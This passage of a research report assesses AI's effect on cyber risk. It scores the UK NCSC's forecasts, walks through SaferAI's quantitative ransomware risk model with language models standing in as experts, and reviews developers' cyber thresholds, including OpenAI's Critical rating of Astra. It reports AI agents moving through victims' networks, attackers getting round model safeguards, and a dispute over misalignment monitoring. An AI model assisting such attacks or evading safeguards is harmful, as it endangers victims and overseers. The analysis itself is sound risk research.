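
The NCSC's view of who would benefit changed more clearly. In 2024 it expected only the best-resourced groups to use AI in advanced ways. In 2025 it still thought only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential, but it expected tools to reach a wider range of attackers. By late 2026 it expected several states to use AI routinely, and criminals or others to use it against infrastructure.

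### Which forecasts came true

Several of the modest forecasts have held up well. In 2024 the NCSC said AI would help thieves pick out valuable data, and the criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations in 2025 used Claude for this. The agency also forecast that AI would give novices some help in making tools. That fits the case of a British ransomware seller who Anthropic thought couldn't have built his product alone.

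In 2025 the NCSC also predicted that criminals would misuse AI tools made for authorised security testing, as they did with ARTEX in 2026. But it had expected skilled criminals to bypass the tools' safeguards and sell the result, whereas anyone could download ARTEX for free.

Another successful forecast was the NCSC's May 2026 warning to defenders. The agency told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI found more flaws, according to the OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). By November, Martin reports, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. This forecast was easier than most because the agency could see that models had already found the flaws.

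### What came sooner than expected

According to the 2024 table, AI would give even highly capable states only minimal help with lateral movement until early 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI agent had itself moved through victims' networks. This suggests that the forecast was wrong for some of the attackers who matter most, though one campaign doesn't make it wrong for most attackers, and few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude for lateral movement.

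The NCSC was also mistaken about what would hold attackers back. It had expected them to need their own stores of malware and exploits to train on. Instead, general-purpose models became good at hacking, and attackers connected them to ordinary security tools. The groups using ARTEX did not have to train a model. General-purpose models also began finding zero-days, which the 2025 assessment had linked to groups that could adapt or build their own systems. NCSC New Zealand noted in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a commercial model, had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Attackers could not simply buy that ability, but the obstacle was Anthropic's restriction on access rather than a lack of data.

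The forecast about full automation is harder to judge. Two OpenAI models took over the Zero Energy range in 2026 without human help. But the NCSC's forecast was about real attacks, and in the best-documented campaigns of 2025 and 2026, people still chose the targets and stepped in at important points. "Unlikely" also allowed for a probability of up to 35%. The forecast may therefore hold until 2027, but its premise that the technical work would keep needing skilled people already looks doubtful.

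The agency was right that a technical surprise was likely, but almost any large advance would have fulfilled that forecast, so the agency deserves little credit for it. The forecast is more useful as a warning against relying on the other judgements for the whole two years.

### Which forecasts nobody can judge

The most prominent forecast of 2024 was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. This forecast is almost impossible to check, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

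According to the 2024 assessment, increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had made effective use of AI. This is a poor test, because attacks were already increasing for other reasons before language models were of much use to criminals.

The NCSC's own incident counts are also hard to use as evidence that AI has increased attacks. The NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn* reports that the agency handled 430 incidents in the year to August 2024. The Next Web reports that 337 incidents needed the agency's support in the year to August 2026. The lower figure doesn't show that attacks fell, because the two counts may not cover quite the same thing and the agency deals with only a small part of all cybercrime.

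Other judgements depend on facts that only governments know. Outsiders can't tell whether any state has a large enough collection of malware to train a model, and a state that trained one would be unlikely to announce it. The forecasts for 2028 can't be checked yet.

Some of these forecasts may be hard to score even then, because their terms are loose. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that consults a model while it runs, or an ordinary program that a model helped someone write. On the second reading, an attack could fulfil the forecast even if AI made little difference to it. Forecasts would be easier to check if they specified the stage of the attack and how much faster or cheaper AI would make it, though investigators would seldom have the evidence.

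### The Five Eyes warning

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning to company boards and technical staff. The agencies said that AI lowers barriers for attackers, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Martin cites their forecast that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

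That was a much shorter timescale than the NCSC had used before. It fits the record rates of software updates over the summer. Attacks were slower to change. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote on 22 September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, and he reported much the same in early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September.

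If that date is right, the rise began about three months after the warning, which fits the alliance's forecast of "months". But the alliance forecast a transformation, and a rise of unpublished size in attacks on familiar weaknesses falls short of that. The delay in recognising the rise shows that even an agency with access to secret intelligence can take weeks to notice a change in the number of attacks.

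### The statement of 1 December 2026

The NCSC used stronger language after the Zero Energy test. Its Peter Haigh wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies reports that the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards.

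This was a blog post rather than a formal assessment, and its language is less exact. "Likely" means 55–75% on the yardstick, but "possible" isn't on it, and "a proportion" could mean one network in a hundred or one in three. The NCSC cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and said such attacks would probably be detectable.

The NCSC asked organisations to install fixes on internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", when the median time in Verizon's earlier data was 32 days. That advice makes sense only if the agency expects attackers to exploit new flaws almost immediately. It also told organisations with old internet-facing systems they can't update, scan or monitor to assume that an intruder may already be inside.

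The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimates of how far they trail closed models. It also said any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. That would include its own May 2025 assessment, which was meant to apply until 2027.

### Whether AI still favours defence

In January 2024 the NCSC said that defensive uses of AI would offset some of the harm, but that more work was needed to find out how much. By December it was more confident, and said in that year's annual review that the benefit of AI to defence would exceed the uplift to attackers.

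The agency has since qualified this view. Tidy reports in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* that, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Horne said advanced AI tools could be a "net positive" for security if people secured them. In November 2026 the agency still gave defenders the advantage, but said they would need direction, investment and disciplined use of AI to realise it.

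Decent evidence supports the optimistic part of this view. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that the government was using AI to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. Martin describes one such effort, Project DROMOS, which the government planned as a four-week pilot and later expanded into live networks. There it found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. Potential problems still need checking, and the review gives no figure for how many the government had fixed.

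Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argued the opposite in September 2026, in the blog post that Martin covers. He wrote that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware makes contact, while a defender's agent often gets none. The defender's agent also acts on the live systems it is meant to protect, so a bad fix or firewall rule can cause the disruption that the defender was trying to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

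Chismon and Horne are probably both right about different parts of the work. An agent looking for flaws gets a clear result whether it works for attackers or defenders, while responding to an intruder or installing a fix involves the uncertainty that Chismon describes. His argument also makes the advice to patch within hours look hard to follow.

The government has allocated the NCSC £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Chismon warned organisations not to wait for agents like these to protect them.

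### How far to trust the judgements

Readers can't inspect the secret evidence or tell how much it contributed. When the UK published the 2025 assessment, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The published text gives conclusions and some reasoning, but doesn't show which judgements rest on intercepted messages and which on public company reports.

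Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources may not be independent. The NCSC works closely with industry, so its view and an AI developer's view may be based partly on the same cases. Martin notes that the chair of the G20's Financial Stability Board and China's top intelligence official had raised concerns similar to those of the Five Eyes. Agreement among rivals deserves attention, but they may all have been reacting to the same announcements about new models. The December statement is easier to check, because AISI published the test behind it.

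Security agencies also have reasons to err on the side of warning. The NCSC will face an inquiry if it plays down a threat and a water company then loses control of its pumps, but if it warns of an attack that never comes, people may credit the warning with preventing it. Its role is to persuade organisations to spend more on security, and *Cyber chief*, the NCSC's press release for the 2026 review, called for urgent investment.

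The NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025 mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, which doesn't fit a simple charge of exaggeration. An agency that only wanted to frighten people would hardly have said that AI offered minimal help with lateral movement, or that fully automated attacks were unlikely. Analysts' reluctance to make bold claims that might embarrass them probably affected these forecasts more than any tendency to overstate the threat. The agency may have been too quick to expect more attacks, but the evidence is too poor to say.

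Exaggeration is easier to find in the publicity than in the assessments themselves. The 2024 assessment judged it "likely" that criminals' use of AI would add to the ransomware threat, which left at least a 25% chance that it wouldn't. The NCSC's press release said that AI was "expected" to do so. In 2026 the headline about attacks on infrastructure within two years left out "highly likely", a term that implies a 10–20% chance that the forecast is wrong.

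So far, the NCSC has made too few clearly testable forecasts to show whether events it calls "highly likely" happen 80–90% of the time. If a longer record included 20 separate forecasts at that level, 16 to 18 should come true. Fewer would suggest overconfidence, and all 20 would suggest that the agency should have used a stronger term. Its published assessments contain dozens of judgements, but many overlap, some depend on conditions such as a lag in defences, and others have no clear outcome.

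## Numerical models of the added risk

Unlike the NCSC's assessments, a numerical risk model estimates the size of an effect as well as its probability, and expresses the result as an amount of harm, usually money lost per year. The most detailed public attempt to model cyberattacks this way came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the same team, applies it to nine kinds of attack.

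The team was responding to a gap in AI companies' safety frameworks, which base safeguards on test scores without estimating the harm. A company that hasn't estimated the harm can't show how much its safeguards reduce it.

The basic formula multiplies four factors, so that new attackers count separately from extra attempts by existing ones:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

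In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI lets each attacker make 15 attempts a year and raises the chance of success to 6%, the expected harm rises to $90 million. The marginal risk is the extra $40 million a year. The harm is 1.8 times as large because there are 1.5 times as many attempts and each is 1.2 times as likely to succeed.

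### Choosing the attacks

The team combined lists of attackers, targets and methods, which gave about 560 possible scenarios. It then chose nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI:

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then changing the bank details on an invoice | Small firms and regional banks |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Buying passwords, then stealing data for extortion | Organisations with sensitive data, such as law firms |
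| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium firms |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, shops and telecoms companies |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware, after exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software | Small and medium firms |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | The same | Large firms |
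| A leading state's hackers | Sabotage | A mid-sized electricity company |
| A leading state's hackers | Sabotage | A large electricity company |
| A leading state's top cyber unit | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | A defence contractor |

For each scenario, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, to list the steps an attacker has to complete. The team included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. In the risk model, an attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

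### Estimating harm without AI

The team's baseline for ransomware attacks on smaller firms, published in full, shows how much guesswork such an estimate involves. The team started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use a larger gang's ransomware and give it a share of the ransom. It assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people and that 40% of those groups attacked firms of the right size. Of the remaining 80, it assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in by exploiting a vulnerability. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

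The team had three estimates of how many attacks each group attempts in a year. The group's working hours suggested 150, past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a group going suggested 400. The team settled on 200. It put the chance of success at 6.4%, after multiplying figures such as 60% for getting in and 50% for running malicious code. Each success costs the victim about $815,000, including $650,000 for recovery. The ransom accounts for only $165,000 of that because the team assumed that 30% of victims pay. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

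10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

There is no reliable data for most of these figures. Criminals advertise their successes but not their failures, and published counts of "attacks" measure very different things. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 500 a day for each person in the team's estimate.

The figures also depend on one another. The team estimated 350 attempts by dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. Using the 6.4% from the final calculation would give nearly 550. One of the team's checks found that if every affiliate earned ransoms at the rate in this scenario, the worldwide total would be about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

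Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad figures. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is evidence that he could spot bad figures, but weaker evidence that a reviewer would catch errors in figures that nobody knows well.

### From test scores to attack factors

The next step is to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had already tried this with one benchmark and one factor in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The December study used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has about 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes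 that pay people to report flaws. It has no comparable human times, so the team had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty and a security expert check part of the ranking.

The team then asked experts to imagine an AI that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually failed at harder ones. The experts estimated how many attacks a ransomware group with full use of that AI would attempt in a year, and how likely the group would be to gain access. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

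This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates per round, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The team asked them to do this for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms.

The experts also discussed obstacles that a hacking test can't measure. Some said that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was getting a ransomware gang to accept you, not the technical work. LockBit, once the leading gang, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a gang. The experts disagreed about whether an AI that was good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

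Some of the factors are only very weakly linked to the benchmarks. The team tied ransom payments to Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a criminal could encrypt a victim's files, but acknowledged that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, although the phishing scenario had the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025. That increase depends mostly on a judgement about what an AI with certain hacking scores could do in an email.

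### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, far more than the experts could provide, so the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the main results. They instructed it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible figures.

The team could compare the simulated experts with real ones only on ransomware against smaller firms. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance of an attacker getting in, were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, sometimes more than ten times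 as large.

The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps only because one language model playing five roles doesn't produce five independent opinions. Some of the simulated experts' estimates fell as the benchmark tasks got harder, which makes little sense because the imagined AI could also do all the easier tasks. But the human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

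Agreement with the human panel doesn't show that either panel was right, since nobody knows the true values. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) are more optimistic about language models as substitutes for expert panels. They argue that models may have learned enough from their training data to make useful estimates, and that panels of models would be cheap enough to use widely. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber study, so the paper develops the same idea but isn't independent support for it.

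### Combining the estimates

The team joined the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box holds a range of possible values, some more likely than others, and arrows show which boxes affect which. The benchmark scores feed into boxes for factors such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each step. Changing a score shifts the ranges in the boxes connected to it.

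A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation 100,000 times. Each time, it picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get the harm. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

Multiplying the best guesses isn't enough because many of the ranges are lopsided. The best guess for the number of ransomware groups was ten, but the plausible range ran from one to 40. One formula the team used for the average adds the lowest value, four times the likeliest value and the highest value, then divides by six, which gives 13.5 groups. If an expert kept the best guess of ten but narrowed the range to between eight and 12, the average would fall to ten and the estimated harm would drop by 26%, although the expert had no reason to expect fewer groups.

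### The estimated increases

With AI as capable as the best models of late 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. One explanation, from the simulated experts' answers, is that existing AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. That is plausible, since some of the human experts in Basque and colleagues' trial lost time on vulnerabilities that a model had made up. But the team also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which can lower the average in the way just described. This may account for much of the two decreases.

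The seven increases show where the simulated experts expected AI to help within a chosen set of attacks. The team had left out attacks where it expected AI to make little difference, so the increases aren't a representative sample of cybercrime either.

In ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' likeliest values changed as follows:

| Factor | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used |
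|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining wider permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

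No factor rises by more than 22% with the AI of late 2025, but multiplying the increases in the first seven rows gives twice as many successful attacks. The same calculation for the last column gives more than four times as many. These are rough calculations from the most likely values, not results of the simulation, but they show how small gains at many steps could combine into a large increase in harm, even if a tester who looked at one step at a time could easily dismiss each gain.

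The simulation gave a very wide range for the total harm in this scenario:

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Likeliest value | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The team calculated the increase from AI by comparing averages, so the small gap between the most likely value of $103 million and the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI added nothing. The baseline came from multiplying best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

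The high estimate for late 2025 is about 200 times the low one. This range is probably too narrow, because the simulated experts tended to be more certain than the human ones. The team advises against using the exact figures to make decisions and suggests using the results to compare risks and set priorities. Those comparisons also require care, because a change in the shape of a range can turn an increase into a decrease.

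### Which factors and stages mattered

The team used Shapley values, a standard method for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it, to estimate how much each factor contributed to an increase. When the factors are multiplied together, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the invented example, the rise in attempts would account for about 69% of the overall increase and the better chance of success for 31%.

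No single factor of the four was the main cause of the increase across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that attacking more often would require more infrastructure and make a group easier for the police to notice. The total number of attacks rose most in the phishing scenario and in the one where criminals buy passwords to steal data.

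The attack stages with the largest gains were breaking in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The detailed results also showed notable gains in moving through the network and obtaining wider permissions. Results varied so much between scenarios that breaking in was among the biggest contributors in some and became less likely to succeed in others. The overall ranking of stages is therefore not a reliable guide for defenders to any particular attack.

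The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI would help attackers move on to larger targets. For ransomware, the number of groups attacking large firms hardly changed. More attackers targeted large electricity companies as AI improved, but successful attacks on them increased more slowly than those on smaller electricity companies.

### Benchmarks that AI has outgrown

The estimates for late 2025 are already old. They are based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench, where it solved 55% of the tasks it attempted, and an OpenAI agent's results on BountyBench, where it found 12.5% of the flaws. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. The estimates in the column for AI that solves the hardest tasks are probably closer to present conditions, but they may also be too low.

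Converting the earlier scores also required awkward arithmetic. The OpenAI agent had found the flaws that the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The team added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of ranks, starting from 1, whose sum didn't exceed 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the risk model treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. The agent had actually missed 12 of those 14 and found three much harder ones.

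Researchers could repeat the exercise with newer benchmarks, but the experts would have to estimate every factor again. A benchmark that becomes too easy for AI within a year may not justify weeks of their time. Saving that time is the best argument for using language models as estimators, despite doubts about the models' accuracy.

### Factors that move together

In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the modellers acknowledge that they treated all factors as independent. In practice, attackers who find that a method works will probably use it more often, and others will copy them.

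Ignoring correlation between a model's inputs can change the average estimate as well as the range. Suppose there are equally likely to be 50 or 150 attackers, and the number of attempts per attacker is equally likely to be 5 or 15. If the two numbers are unrelated, the expected total is 1,000 attempts. But if both are high when crime is profitable and low when it isn't, the total will be either 250 or 2,250, with an average of 1,250. At a 5% success rate and $1 million in harm per success, the expected harm is then $62.5 million rather than $50 million.

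The simulation captures a little of this because each run uses one expert's estimates throughout, and an expert who expects many attackers may also expect many attempts. The modellers did not add explicit links between the factors because the experts would have had to estimate the strength of each link too. That is reasonable, since the experts already had 50 sets of estimates to make, but it probably makes the estimated risk of a very bad year too low.

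Very large losses cause a similar problem. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance cost about as much as 7,700 of the ransomware attacks in the baseline. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme cases account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling such cases separately.

### Defenders and safeguards

The estimates also leave out any response by defenders, because the team reasoned that attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders would. That may be right for a year or so, but the omission is large when software makers are using AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws. In the invented example, if owners installed fixes sooner and cut the chance of success from 6% to 4%, the harm would be $60 million instead of $90 million. AI would then have added $10 million to the yearly loss, a quarter of the original estimate.

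The team also assumed that every attacker in a scenario could use the AI without restrictions, by getting around a closed model's safeguards or modifying an open-weight model. If safeguards kept half of the 100 attackers from using the AI at all, the total harm would be $70 million, and the added harm would fall from $40 million to $20 million. If the calculation included the probability that an attacker can use the AI, a company could estimate how much harm its safeguards prevent, but it would first need to know how often they fail.

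Mistakes in the baseline affect the dollar figures more than they affect the proportional increase. If the invented example had 300 attackers instead of 100, AI would still multiply the harm by 1.8, but it would add $120 million instead of $40 million. A government deciding how much to spend on defence needs the dollar figure, which is less reliable. It also can't get a national or worldwide total by adding up the nine scenarios, because the team had to make each one narrow enough for experts to estimate.

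### Other ways to put a number on the risk

The cost measure proposed by Rodriguez and colleagues doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers and is easier to check against real work. But using it to estimate harm also requires estimating how criminals respond to lower costs. Murray and colleagues include such responses in their estimates of attackers and attempts, and consider the two approaches complementary.

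Some researchers ask experts about the final outcome directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The specialists' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities. Asking directly takes far fewer questions than breaking an attack into steps, and experts can allow for routes to disaster that a list of steps would miss. But *Quantitative AI risk assessment* cautions that each expert might be imagining a different scenario. Breaking the attack into steps at least shows where the experts disagree.

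Another option is to use broad bands instead of precise figures. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others in which each band covers a different order of magnitude. Such bands suit the uncertainty in the ransomware scenario, where the high estimate is 200 times the low one, but they couldn't distinguish a doubling of harm from no change.

Nuclear engineers faced similar doubts when they began estimating the probability of severe accidents. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts how a major American reactor study drew heavy criticism in 1975 and the nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings four years later. But the study made its assumptions explicit, so critics had something specific to correct. The comparison supports publishing rough estimates, although attackers, unlike reactors, change their methods to get around defences.

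Murray and colleagues hope to test their method by publishing predictions before new uplift trials report their results. They also expect that AI able to solve all of BountyBench would increase the number of attacks per ransomware group enough for security companies to notice. It would be hard to show that AI caused such an increase, but the absence of one would be easier to interpret. If the risk model predicted ten times the damage and yearly losses barely changed, the team would have good reason to revise its estimates.

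## Thresholds set by developers and regulators

Developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model, because estimates of harm as uncertain as SaferAI's give them little help. To set a threshold, a developer describes an ability that a model might gain and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. The developer can test a model for the ability, but can only guess what criminals would do with it.

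### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first thresholds in December 2023, nine months after it released GPT-4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four levels of cyber risk. A model rates "low" if it helps attackers only with work such as translation or picking out useful parts of confidential material, which is roughly what GPT-4's testers had found. It rates "medium" if it makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed at key tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped these two levels and reworded the others:

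| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Without human help, the model develops high-value exploits "against hardened targets", or carries out a whole operation once someone supplies a detailed strategy | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
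| Critical | Without human help, the model builds "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels, across all software projects", or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, except that the exploits need only work "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |

A hardened system has had unnecessary features removed and extra protections turned on, so that a single flaw seldom gives an intruder control. The thresholds don't specify how much protection a system needs to count as hardened. The 2025 wording is easier for a model to meet at both levels, because "reasonably hardened" is weaker than "hardened" and no model was likely to break all software.

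OpenAI also changed its rules for release. In 2023, it planned to score each model again after adding safeguards and release it only if the remaining risk was medium or lower. Since 2025, it has rated only the model's ability. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal advisory group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

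OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $200 billion is nearly ten times the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The framework also leaves out much ordinary crime. In the 2023 version, OpenAI tested social engineering under a separate heading, persuasion. It removed that heading in 2025 and now handles persuasion through its usage rules. Yet fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses reported to the FBI, and SaferAI's largest estimated increase was in a phishing scenario. A model could add billions of dollars a year to fraud losses without coming near either cyber threshold.

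The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to release a critical-risk model if a rival had already done so. OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Safeguards only slightly stronger than the rival's could satisfy the last condition.

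### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, bases its threshold on whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is close to a definition of marginal risk. It addresses the central question more directly than OpenAI's list of feats does, but it is harder to test because someone has to estimate the harm.

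The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further investigation and raised the possibility of giving different users different levels of access. Anthropic later tiered access in this way for its Mythos models. A company can restrict a model without having set a threshold, but outsiders then have no earlier commitment to hold it to.

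The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks, including cyber offence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same category, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or by increasing the impact they can achieve. Lowering barriers mostly gives uplift to novices, while increasing impact mostly gives it to people who can already attack.

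The Code names the hazard but doesn't specify how much uplift is too much. Each developer defines its own levels of risk and explains why they are acceptable. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, so the company still decided where the threshold was.

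Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new legislation is incorporating these frameworks into reporting requirements. Vague wording in a company's framework can therefore make its legal duties unclear.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's models improved quickly on the company's older cyber tests. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity risk.

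In the same period, OpenAI explained that High meant a model that could either develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. The first criterion is hard to distinguish from the Critical threshold, which also concerns zero-days in hardened systems. Critical differs only in requiring the model to work without human help and succeed against many such systems.

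In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A dispute followed over what the rating required. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do.

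The framework's table does not attach this condition to the requirement for these safeguards. The phrase about autonomy is in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. The critics' reading is more natural, though the table is worded loosely enough to allow OpenAI's.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

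OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The thresholds evidently had some effect, since OpenAI accepted delays and considerable costs. But it never stopped all development, and continued the work that met its new requirements, as its own rule allows once it has specified a standard.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

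### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating on automated tests and expert-supervised attacks. In the headline result, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a description of each flaw and the fix.

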